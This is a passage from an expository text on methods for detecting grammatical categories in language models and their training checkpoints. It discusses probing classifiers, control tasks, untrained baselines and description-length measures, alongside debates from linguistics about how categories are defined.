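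A probe can also predict the label from the identity of the word, which is how probes could score well on untrained networks. *Table* is a noun in almost every sentence, so recognising the word is almost always enough to label it correctly. If 90 of 100 test words also appeared in the probe's training data with the same label, a lookup table would get at least 90 right. Researchers can keep the test words out of the training data, or use words like *walk*, which is a noun in *the walk* and a verb in *they walk*. Neither step is enough by itself, because the activation at *walk* also carries information about the previous word. The probe may learn that whatever follows *the* is a noun, and whether that counts as finding the category depends on how the researcher defines it.

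With features, the circularity comes in when the researcher names them. Suppose the inputs that activate a feature most strongly are *people*, *students* and *bloggers*. The researcher calls it "plural nouns for humans" and checks the name on *teachers* and *voters*, which also activate it. These words were unlikely to expose a mistake, because they resemble the words that suggested the name. Better tests would be the singular noun *committee*, which should activate the feature if it stands for groups of people, and *wolves*, which should activate it if it stands for plurals of living things. It also helps to check inputs that activate the feature weakly, because a name based on the strongest examples may describe only a small part of what the feature responds to.

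A researcher can create a positive result by choosing the layer, checkpoint or threshold on the test data. If a model has no information about a category, it will answer 50 out of 100 two-choice questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 5. With 12 layers and 20 checkpoints, the researcher has 240 scores to choose from, and if these were independent, the best would typically be about 64. A single test would produce a score that high by chance only about once in 300 attempts. Scores from neighbouring layers and checkpoints are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, though still present.

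Estimates of when a model learns a category are just as vulnerable to chance. If a researcher examines one layer at 20 checkpoints and dates the onset to the first with at least 60 correct answers, a model that never learns anything has a 44% chance of appearing to have an onset, assuming the scores are independent. Requiring three such checkpoints in a row lowers the chance to about 0.04%. To correct for the choice of layer, the researcher can choose it using one set of questions and report the score on another.

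### The comparative fallacy

In all these examples, we assume that we know the right category and are unsure only whether the model has it. With a partly trained model, we may be looking for the wrong category.

Researchers who study second-language learners met this problem decades ago. In *The Comparative Fallacy in Interlanguage Studies*, Bley-Vroman (1983) criticised describing a learner's language with concepts from the language being learned, such as "error" and "obligatory context" (a place where the mature language requires a particular form). According to *How to Avoid the Comparative Fallacy during Data Analysis* (2004), he showed that such concepts can lead to incorrect and unrevealing analyses of what the learner is doing.

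Suppose a learner of English marks the plural only when no number word already shows it, as Hungarian does. The learner says *dogs* but *three dog*, and *students* but *ten student*. In a recording with 100 contexts where English requires a plural, 40 have a number word before the noun, and the learner supplies the plural ending in the other 60. Scored against English, the learner is 60% correct and looks inconsistent, despite following one rule in all 100 contexts. The score depends on the recording as much as on the learner's rule, because it would fall if the learner used number words more often.

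A checkpoint might group together all the words that can come directly after *the*, including both nouns and adjectives. If a researcher compares this group with a list of 50 nouns, 20 adjectives and 30 verbs, it will match the noun labels on 80 of the 100 words, because it includes the nouns and excludes the verbs but also includes the adjectives. A different checkpoint with a real noun category that doesn't yet cover 20 rare nouns on the list would also score 80%.

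A rise from 80% to 100% would then mean that the first model had split a class in two, while the second had extended an existing category to rare words. Both changes would look like the gradual learning of nouns on a graph of accuracy. To tell them apart, the researcher has to check whether the words the model gets wrong have something in common. If all 20 of those words are adjectives, the model probably has a consistent system that English grammar has no name for.

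For language models, there is a reply to the charge of fallacy that isn't available for human learners. A model is trained to predict mature text, so a grouping that fits this text badly makes its predictions less accurate. English is therefore more than a norm that the researcher imposes from outside, and it makes sense to say that a model has made an error if it predicts *is* after *the dogs*. This justifies measuring how close the model's predictions are to English, but not describing its groupings in the terms of English grammar. An early grouping of nouns with adjectives might even improve predictions faster than a noun category would, because it helps the model predict what follows *the*, one of the most common words in the text.

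A researcher can avoid the fallacy altogether by describing every checkpoint in its own terms, but then it becomes hard to say what has changed between two checkpoints. Linguists who compare languages face the same difficulty and disagree about how to solve it.

### Whether categories have defining properties

So far, "noun" has meant a class with clear membership. Philosophers and linguists have doubted that categories work this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Categorization* recounts Wittgenstein's observation that everyday categories such as games have no defining conditions. According to the entry, his point was that people impose a definition that suits their goals when they use such a category.

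Grammar looks more orderly, because linguists have explicit tests. The teaching material *Pushing the boundaries of word classes* lists several for English adjectives. An adjective can stand before a noun, it can follow *be*, and it can take a modifier like *very*. Most adjectives pass all three tests, but some don't:

| Word | Before a noun | After *be* | After *very* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fat* | *the fat man* | *he is fat* | *very fat* |
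| *afraid* | no | *he is afraid* | *very afraid* |
| *main* | *the main reason* | no | no |

William Croft, a linguist who compares languages, argues that constructions differ in which words they accept, and that linguists have no prior principle for choosing which constructions to use as the tests that define a category. In his 2001 book, *Radical Construction Grammar*, he called the usual choice opportunistic, because linguists pick the tests that give the classes they expected and explain away the rest.

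His own solution is to define each category relative to one construction. On this view, English has one class of words that can stand between *the* and a noun, and another that can follow *be*. The two classes overlap heavily, but no general category of adjective underlies them. *Linguistic typology in construction grammar terms* (Croft and Van Gysel) likewise treats nouns, verbs and subjects as categories that emerge from a language's constructions, not as its basic units.

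Aarts defended the traditional method against Croft. In the account of their exchange in Times Higher Education's *Syntactic Gradience* (2008), Aarts keeps categories with sharp boundaries and weighs the evidence when the tests give conflicting results. On this view, *afraid* is an adjective because it passes more of the tests for adjectives than for any other category. But Croft's objection still applies to the weighing, since somebody has to decide which tests to include and how much each one counts.

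For partly trained models, this choice can determine the result. Suppose a model learns at step 500 which words go between *the* and a noun, and at step 2,000 which words go after *very*. Adjectives then appear as a category at step 500 by the first test and at step 2,000 by the second. A researcher who looks at both curves and then picks the one that fits a theory has done what Croft complains of. Reporting both curves avoids this problem but no longer gives a single date for the category.

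### Concepts for comparison

Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, distinguished two things that linguists often call by the same name. A descriptive category belongs to one language. Speakers must form such categories to use the language, and linguists need them to describe it. A comparative concept is a tool that linguists make to compare languages. It has no psychological reality, and it can be more or less useful but not right or wrong.

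His example of a comparative concept is the dative case, which he defines as a marker whose functions include marking the recipient of verbs like *give*, *lend* and *sell*, when the language marks the recipient differently from the thing given. The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative both match this definition. The Dative-Accusative of Nivkh, a language of the Russian Far East, does not, despite its name, because it never marks the recipient of such verbs. Two cases that match are alike in this one respect, but each has many other uses that the definition leaves out, so the match doesn't make them the same category.

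Many studies of checkpoints can usefully be read as comparisons with a definition the researcher chose. A researcher can define "noun" for comparison, measure how well each checkpoint matches the definition, and plot the result. The curve is legitimate, and it becomes misleading only when the researcher takes a match as proof that the model has a category with the same members.

Haspelmath also warns that, well into the nineteenth century, grammarians described languages without cases in terms of the six cases of Latin. In English, *to John* was a dative, *of John* a genitive and *O John* a vocative. He concedes that readers could use such descriptions to tell acceptable expressions from unacceptable ones. Modern linguists reject them because they give no insight into how English is organised. A probe would not help expose this problem, because it could probably recover most of the Latin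 case labels in English text from words like *to*, *of* and *from*.

Reiner rejects this distinction in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing* and argues that Haspelmath's comparative concepts are simply categories that hold across languages. If she is right, matching the dative definition would make the Russian and Finnish cases instances of the same category. We would still not know what a learner has learned, because a word can meet a linguist's definition of a noun even if the learner has stored nothing about it except a few phrases.

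### Innate, induced or illusory

In the title of a 2017 chapter, Ben Ambridge asked whether children's syntactic categories are innate, induced or illusory. If they are innate, a child is born with something like a noun category and only has to learn which words belong to it. If they are induced, the child builds the category from what it hears. If they are illusory, the child has only stored instances and a sense of which ones are similar, and the categories exist only in the linguist's description.

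Ambridge had already argued against the innate option in *Child language acquisition: Why universal grammar doesn't help* (Ambridge, Pine and Lieven, 2014). They concluded that universal grammar doesn't help with several problems, including how children identify syntactic categories. A child who is born with the category noun but has never heard English still has to work out that *dog* belongs to it and *bark* usually doesn't. In *Exemplar-learning and schematization in a usage-based account of syntactic acquisition*, Abbot-Smith and Tomasello (2006) object instead that early speech depends heavily on particular words and on how often children hear them, which would be unexpected if children had classical categories from the start.

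The illusory option has an appealing precedent in research on how people classify objects. People judge a robin to be more bird-like than a chicken. An exemplar theory explains this without a stored idea of a bird, because a robin resembles more of the birds that people have met. According to Houghton and Kapatsinski, Ambridge extended this reasoning in 2020 to patterns of verbs and their objects, which he explained as generalisations over stored sentences. In a reply to his critics the same year, he moved to a middle position, which Houghton and Kapatsinski count among the accounts in which abstractions exist but learners build them from instances.

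A language model starts from random weights, so nobody expects it to have an innate noun category. The category could still be induced or illusory, and most detection tests look for results that both options predict.

### Diagnostics that the researcher holds back

There is a good reply to Croft's scepticism that also applies to models. In *discovery procedures vs. diagnostics*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, Croft (2020) repeated his charge that arguments for syntactic theories carry "hidden fallacies". He was answering a message that quoted an older response by the linguist Pieter Seuren. Seuren wrote that linguists have known since the 1950s that they can't derive categories mechanically from the places where words occur. They therefore propose categories as hypotheses and check whether a grammar built on them gives the right results.

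Psychologists have a similar principle for things they can't observe directly. In their 1955 paper on construct validity, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl considered how to validate a test when no single measurement defines the quality it is meant to measure. For a test of anxiety, for example, researchers must state how anxiety should relate to things they can observe, such as behaviour under stress, and check whether the test scores fit these predictions. The concept of anxiety becomes more credible as more predictions come true.

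In grammar, this means that a category is justified when one set of tests predicts the results of others. A linguist could group words by whether they follow *the* and take a plural *-s*, then predict which words can follow *my* or be the subject of *is*. Most words in the group will pass these new tests. Words that begin with *b* also form a group, but membership in it predicts nothing else. So the choice of tests is less arbitrary than Croft's criticism suggests. If the results of the tests are strongly correlated, a linguist who starts with a different pair will get much the same class.

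The cluster is never perfect. *Furniture* follows *the* and *my* but has no plural. One can call it an exceptional noun or divide nouns into countable and uncountable classes. The held-out tests help with this decision too. *Furniture*, *advice* and *luggage* also can't follow *a* or *many*, but all three can follow *much*. The division is worth making because it predicts such facts. A separate class for *main* would be less useful, because few words behave like it.

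Held-out tests are weaker evidence, however, that a learner has the category. A test can be held out from the researcher's definition of the class or from the learner's training data. A researcher may define nouns without using the fact that *dog* follows *my*, but the model has probably been trained on thousands of examples of *my dog*. In English, words that pass one test for nouns tend to pass the others. The same pattern will appear in the output of any model that reproduces English well, even one that only stores each word's contexts separately. For familiar words, then, a researcher may show that nouns form a real class in the training text and mistake this for a discovery about the model.

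The invented word *blap* meets the stricter condition because the model has seen it only after *the*, so the agreement test is new to the model as well. A researcher with access to the training data can look for real words like this, such as a rare noun that never occurs in the plural, or create them by removing selected sentences before training a new model.

As with *wug*, passing the test doesn't rule out analogy, so the category could still be illusory. To separate the two accounts, a researcher could vary how typical the contexts are. Some invented words would appear in sentences like those of hundreds of familiar nouns, and others would follow *the* in otherwise unusual sentences. Analogy should work much better for the first group, just as people recognise a robin as a bird more easily than they do a chicken. A learner that has a single noun class and recognises its members by *the*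 should treat both groups alike.

A neural network may well fall between these extremes, because it uses the same weights for the class and for its members. Houghton and Kapatsinski cite an early example, the network David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 to produce English past tenses. In such a network, new words will probably benefit from the class to different degrees, which the researcher can measure.

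## Reading a category from activations with a trained classifier

Researchers can use tests with invented words to infer a category from a model's predictions. If they have access to the model's activations, they can also look for the category there by training a probe to tell nouns from other words. Probes usually score well, but it is hard to tell how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the probe, the labels and the choice of words.

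### A probing study step by step

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions with LSTM layers. Their labels came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. The 45 tags separate singular nouns from plural ones and common nouns from names.

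Hewitt and Liang ran the sentences through ELMo, whose weights stayed fixed, and kept the activation that one layer computed for each word. Each activation was a vector of 1,024 numbers. They trained the probe on 39,832 sentences and scored it on others. The simplest probe they used was linear:

probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, *W* is a matrix with 45 rows and 1,024 columns, and *b* is a list of 45 numbers. For each tag, the probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight from that tag's row, adds up the results, and adds the tag's entry in *b*. Softmax turns these 45 scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With only three tags and scores of 2, 1 and −1, the probabilities would be 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

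Training adjusts the roughly 46,000 numbers in *W* and *b* until the correct tags get high probabilities. The researcher then freezes the probe and counts how often its most probable tag is right in the held-out sentences. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 97.2% right.

A linear probe can succeed only if flat boundaries separate the activations for different tags. This would happen if ELMo grouped nouns together, but it might also happen if each word just had a stable vector, which even a random network provides. This is because a flat boundary in 1,024 dimensions can separate many arbitrary sets of words.

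### Memorised words

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. They drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so *dog* might be tagged as a preposition everywhere. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, which gave the control task a similar mix of labels to the real tagging task. The random tags don't correspond to any grammatical category, so a probe has to learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

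| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets the probe combine numbers from the activation before it scores the tags. With 1,000 hidden units, the probe's accuracy rose by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity almost entirely helped it memorise. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and removed part of this ability to memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

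The larger probe often tagged *Systems* in the company name *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural name, although the Treebank treats it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe found signs of a plural and signs of a name separately in the activation and combined them itself. If so, the probe had built a category that the network might not have. The linear probe made this mistake much less often, but it was worse at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as *rental equipment*.

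A selectivity of 26 doesn't mean that grammar accounts for 26 points of the score, because a probe trained on real tags may still get many words right from memory. The control score also depends on the network being probed. Each word's random tag depends on which word it is, and the network's activations carry that information, so a network that makes words easy to identify will raise the control score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, and reports 74.48% accuracy on random tags. This would make prompting the least selective method in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper pointed the other way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task.

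### Words the probe has not seen

Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task cannot exceed the share of test tokens whose words also occur in the probe's training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Keeping the test words out of that data therefore removes the benefit of memorising. The probe can then label *table* correctly only if the word's activations resemble those of the nouns in the probe's training data. This is close to Berko's test, except that *table* is new only to the probe and occurred many times in the network's training data.

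This split does not remove every shortcut. ELMo builds its word vectors from letters, so a probe might classify a noun it was not trained on by an ending such as *-tion*. It might also use traces of the previous word, such as *the*, which remain in the activation.

A control task rules out only the shortcut it imitates, so researchers have to adapt it to their question. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses random tags for each word, because its probes also predict parts of speech. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) needed a different control. They predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run of a model will work. Copying works more often for activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone.

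The study trained one set of control probes with a single random label for each position, and another with the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so they were detecting more than position. A study of nouns could similarly give a random label to each *preceding* word, which would show how accurate a probe can be just by recognising that word, such as *the*.

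### What an untrained network provides

Whereas control tasks change the labels, the untrained baseline keeps the real labels and replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that probes on untrained LSTM networks were almost as good at tagging parts of speech as probes on trained ones. According to Hewitt and Liang's account of the study, the trained networks did clearly better only when the probes had less training data. A smaller training set covers fewer words, so the probe has to rely more on what the words have in common. Zhang and Bowman also found that individual words were easiest to identify from the activations of untrained networks.

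Hewitt and Liang made a similar comparison with a linear probe. The last column follows from the other two.

| Activations | Real tags (%) | Selectivity | Random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 75.7 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 71.2 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 65.2 |

Probes on layer 2 are only 0.3 points more accurate than probes on an untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that layer 2 is still more informative about grammar, because individual words are harder to identify from it, so a probe that reaches the same accuracy must use something the network has learned. This argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Layer 2 beats the untrained layer by 10.8 points on selectivity, and 10.5 of those points come from worse performance on the random tags. The comparison establishes that training made individual words harder to read from the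 activations, but it doesn't directly show that a grammatical category took their place.

Hewitt and Liang's baseline was an untrained layer that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so it contained much of what ELMo had learned about single words. Comparing ELMo with this baseline shows what the trained layers add to those vectors. Measuring the full effect of training requires a baseline network whose word vectors are also random, such as Pythia's step-0 checkpoint.

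### Description length

Accuracy doesn't show how much training a probe needed. Two probes may both reach 97%, one after a hundred examples and the other after a million. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for this difference.

A hypothetical sender has activations and their labels, and wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 6.6 bits for 0.01, so confident mistakes add many bits. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of categories, so the labels for 100 tokens in four categories take 100 × 2 = 200 bits.

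The receiver starts without the trained probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to share it. In the variational code, the sender transmits the probe's weights, and a complicated probe takes more bits than a simple one. In the online code, the sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode and decode the next one, and retrain on all the labels sent so far. If the category is easy to read from the activations, the number of bits per label falls quickly.

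Suppose a researcher encodes the 100 labels with a model's activations, and then does the same with those of an untrained network:

| Tokens | Trained model (bits) | Untrained network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20 | 20 |
| 11–25 | 18 | 27 |
| 26–50 | 20 | 33 |
| 51–100 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 120 |

The trained model's activations save 120 of the 200 bits, but the untrained network's would have saved 80. Training therefore accounts for 40 bits. Without the baseline, the researcher would have attributed all 120 to training. Even the 40 bits might come from a property that only correlates with the category. For example, if the four categories were noun, verb, adjective and other, a model that had learned which words refer to physical objects would also save bits.

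Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the online code needed about 96,000 bits to send the real tags and 515,000 to send the random ones. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. The variational code gave similar results, and the conclusions held across ten versions of the probe.

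Some of this gap comes from the control task itself. Nobody can predict the random tag of a word that hasn't come up yet, so random tags would take many bits to send whatever the network had learned. Comparing trained and untrained networks on the same real tags avoids this problem.

### Can activations contain more than the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If a probe is supposed to measure how much information activations contain about a label, the natural measure is mutual information:

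*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*T* is the label and *R* is the activation. *H*(*T*) is an ideal observer's uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the activation, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it.

A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain any information about the label that the sentence doesn't. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, the network loses no information either, because one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about nouns as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues made this argument about BERT, a transformer that predicts masked words, but it applies to other networks too. They conclude that, on this definition of information, we know this before running any experiment.

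The argument is especially awkward for the study of partly trained models. It doesn't mention training at all. A network with random weights will also give practically every sentence different activations, so the information about nouns would be the same at step 0 as at the end. (Activations in a next-word model leave out the later words of the sentence, but they do so at every checkpoint.)

Pimentel and colleagues also reject the preference for simple probes, because any probe gives only a lower bound on the information in the activations, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the answer. They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, given that learning a language involves memorising words. Speakers do memorise words, but in a probing study the probe may have done the memorising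 instead of the network. To find out whether the *network* groups words together, we have to separate what it has stored from what the probe has stored.

The usual reply is that probes measure how easily information can be extracted, which training can change. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can use only the original. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation and urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. One such definition is description length, which counts the data or weights needed to read the labels.

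Linear probes are of particular interest because they detect information in a form that later layers could readily use, since those layers begin by multiplying activations by matrices. A researcher has to intervene on the activations to find out whether later layers do use that information.

The experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how hard it is to measure information without also measuring how easy it is to extract. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, using the best of 50 probes for each comparison. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits before probing, 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT. But in six of the eleven languages, the estimates for BERT were no better than those for fastText, or slightly worse. In theory BERT can't be worse, because its activations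 identify the word and also contain other information. The probes had failed to extract all the information from a limited amount of data.

These results also suggest that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of how a network uses context, since a word's identity nearly determines its part of speech. BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages when the task was to label the grammatical relation between two words, but its advantage was at most 12% of the initial uncertainty.

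### Distances in a syntax tree

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) presents a probe for relations between words. The probe is based on dependency trees, in which a link connects each word to the one it depends on. In *The dog chased a cat*, the links are *the–dog*, *dog–chased*, *cat–chased* and *a–cat*. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so *dog* and *cat* are 2 apart, and *the* and *a* are 4 apart.

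The structural probe looks for a matrix *B* that turns these distances into distances between activations:

*d*(*i*, *j*)² = (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))ᵀ(*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))

The probe subtracts one word's activation from the other's, multiplies the difference by *B*, and adds up the squares of the entries. If the multiplication gave the vector (1, 1) for *dog* and *cat*, the squared distance would be 1 + 1 = 2, the same as their distance in the tree. Training adjusts a single *B*, shared by all sentences, to minimise the average gap between the squared distances and the tree distances over all pairs of words in each sentence.

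To score the probe, Hewitt and Manning linked the words in each new sentence so that the total predicted distance was as small as possible, then counted the correct links.

| Activations | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 59.8 |
| No network: each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 |

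The untrained layer is again a strong baseline, but here the trained layer is 17 points better, compared with less than one point for parts of speech. A list of words and their tags does not help much with distances, because the same two nouns can be close together in one sentence and far apart in another. The structure also takes up few dimensions. The score stopped improving once *B*'s output reached between 64 and 128 numbers, compared with 1,024 in the activations of the larger models.

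The percentage of correct links doesn't measure how much syntax a network contains. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the structural probe with a more conventional parser that has the same number of adjustable weights. The parser scored higher in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. Hewitt and Manning had expected other probes to score higher. They were testing the strict hypothesis that a single notion of distance covers every pair of words.

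### What misleads syntactic probes

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) checked which sentences these probes get wrong. They trained structural probes on BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama 2. They also used the Polar Probe, an extension that predicts the direction and type of each link. They tested the probes on ordinary English and on 80,000 artificial sentences.

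The probes tended to link words that were close together. In sentences like *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, putting three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes also struggled with links deep in the tree, and at a depth of ten they did no better than the raw activations without a trained matrix.

The Polar Probe did even worse when another noun stood next to the verb. In sentences such as *The mouse by the cat moves*, it was wrong more often than right, because it tended to attach the verb to *cat*. It made more mistakes when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and still more when the verb had the wrong form. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that earlier studies found the opposite effect on language models' own predictions, where a second noun of the same number makes a model more confident of the correct verb.

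The source of these errors is unclear. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which biases the probe towards short distances. The models might also encode syntax in a form that no linear map can capture, or might not represent the tree accurately. These explanations have different implications for what the models have learned, but the probe's score is the same under each.

The probes were about as accurate on surprising words as on predictable ones, which suggests that they hadn't merely picked up on common word combinations. But the surprising words were still familiar to the model. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite earlier work by Hall Maudslay and Cotterell in which syntactic probes didn't generalise to Jabberwocky sentences, which keep English grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. This suggests that the probes rely partly on familiar words.

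### The published record

The 2026 review by Graichen and colleagues assessed 147 probing studies, 85% of which recovered syntactic information from the activations. Of the 56 that identified where probes worked best, most found that it was in the middle layers. Graichen and colleagues warn that studies with positive results are more likely to be published, which would inflate the success rate.

If probes measure how well models have learned each part of grammar, they should fail more often on the parts where models perform worse. On BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs, the typical model chose the grammatical sentence more than 85% of the time for every kind of agreement. It scored below 75% on phenomena that also involve meaning, such as which noun *himself* can refer to, or where words like *ever* can appear. In other tests across many languages, models were better than average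 on parts of speech and agreement and worse on negation, argument structure (which phrases a verb takes) and hierarchical structure.

Probing studies showed no substantial differences of this kind. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe does not reliably indicate how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them. But the comparison is rough, because the review sorted probing studies by whether they recovered the information, had mixed results or failed. A phenomenon with barely adequate scores would therefore count the same as one with near-perfect scores.

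Probing has also become less common. The number of probing studies of BERT-like models in the review fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Yonatan Belinkov's influential critique of the method.

### Predicting activations from categories

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turned the method around. Their encoding probe starts from a list of a word's properties and tries to predict its activation. They measure the share of the variation in the activations that the probe fails to predict:

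unexplained variance = 1 − *R*²

The researcher fits the probe with all the properties, then removes one group and fits it again. If the unexplained variation rises from 50% to 53% without the grammatical properties, they explain 3 percentage points that the other properties don't. If word identity already explained everything the grammatical properties do, removing them would not change the figure, even if an ordinary probe could easily read them from the activations. A related method, conditional probing, predicts properties from activations as usual, but also gives the probe the word's identity and checks whether the activation still improves its predictions.

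Shen and colleagues applied the encoding probe to BERT's representations of about 180,000 tokens. They used fastText vectors for the words themselves and an automatic parser for the grammatical properties. Removing either group of features left more of the variation unexplained, so both contributed independently, the words more than the grammar.

A classifier can decode a property from a model's activations even when that property has very little influence on the activations as a whole. In one test, researchers further trained a speech model to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still recognise speech sounds from its top layers, but the sounds explained almost none of the variation there, which was nearly all due to who was speaking. Even so, a small part of the variation could still matter a great deal for what the model predicts.

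The result is good evidence that BERT's activations reflect more than a fixed vector for each word, but weaker evidence that they reflect a category such as noun. FastText captures a word's identity only approximately, so some of what looks like grammar may be lexical information that the vectors don't capture. The grammatical properties also included the word's position and the length of the sentence, which have little to do with nouns. To isolate the category, a researcher would have to remove only the part-of-speech labels.

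## Following a category through training

Most probing studies so far describe a network at one point in training. To find out when a category appears, researchers can repeat the measurement at many checkpoints and plot the scores. Saphra and Lopez (2018) did this in *Language Models Learn POS First*, when most researchers still asked only whether language models represent linguistic structure. They found that models learned parts of speech early but kept learning about a text's topic throughout training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues later did the same with MultiBERTs.

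The shape of curves like these, and the date a researcher takes from them, depend partly on choices unrelated to the model.

### Refitted and fixed probes

A researcher can train a new probe at every checkpoint to test whether any direction in that checkpoint's activations separates nouns from other words. Alternatively, the researcher can train one probe, for example on the final checkpoint, and apply it unchanged to the earlier ones. This tests whether the direction that separates nouns in the finished model already did so earlier in training.

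Suppose that activations consist of only two numbers and that half the test words are nouns:

| Step | Nouns | Other words | Refitted probe | Probe from step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 100% | 50% |
| 8,000 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 100% | 100% |

The fixed probe from step 8,000 classifies a word as a noun if the second number in its representation is above 1, so it finds no nouns at step 2,000. The refitted probe shows that the model already separated nouns from other words by then, but along a different direction. Researchers need the refitted probe to find when the model first distinguishes nouns, but only the fixed probe can show whether the finished model still uses the direction from step 8,000.

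A fixed probe can also fail because all the activations have shifted together. If nouns were at (0, 5) and other words at (0, 3), the probe would classify every word as a noun, even though the direction and the gap are the same as at step 8,000. Subtracting the average activation at each checkpoint solves this problem. Fixed probes work only within one training run, because networks that start from different random weights need not use the same direction for the same purpose.

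Refitting the probe causes a different problem, because each score also depends on how well the probe was trained. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained probes on text models and on Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model that learns from recordings by filling in masked stretches of sound. They found that their probes were sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. For one task, the best rate was 67 times higher for the largest speech model than for the smaller ones. The best rate may also differ between checkpoints of the same model, so if a researcher picks the rate that suits the last checkpoint, poor scores at earlier ones might only mean that the rate was wrong for them.

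Researchers can also compare the probes themselves by measuring how much their directions overlap. Orhan and colleagues did this for two probes on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, one for noun meanings and one for syntax. On a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), the overlap was about 0.04, roughly what chance predicts. Each probe used 200 directions out of 5,120, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 200/5,120, or 0.039, on average.

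The same baseline matters when comparing checkpoints. If noun probes from steps 2,000 and 8,000 overlapped by 0.5, that would be about 13 times the chance level and strong evidence that the finished model had kept part of the early distinction. Orhan and colleagues, however, suggest that values below 0.6 probably mean that two sets of directions are not aligned.

### Scores that start above chance

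A probe's score for nouns doesn't start at zero, since probes can do well on networks with random weights. Subtracting the untrained score from all later ones corrects for this only if the information the probe used at step 0 stays equally available throughout training. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that it doesn't, because individual words were harder to identify from ELMo's trained layers than from an untrained one.

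Suppose a noun probe scores 80% at step 0 entirely by recognising words, and 82% at step 4,000. If the probe could reach only 65% by recognising words at step 4,000, the other 17 points would depend on something the network had learned, even though the score rose by only 2 points. To detect this, a researcher has to repeat the control task at every checkpoint or keep the test words out of the probe's training data.

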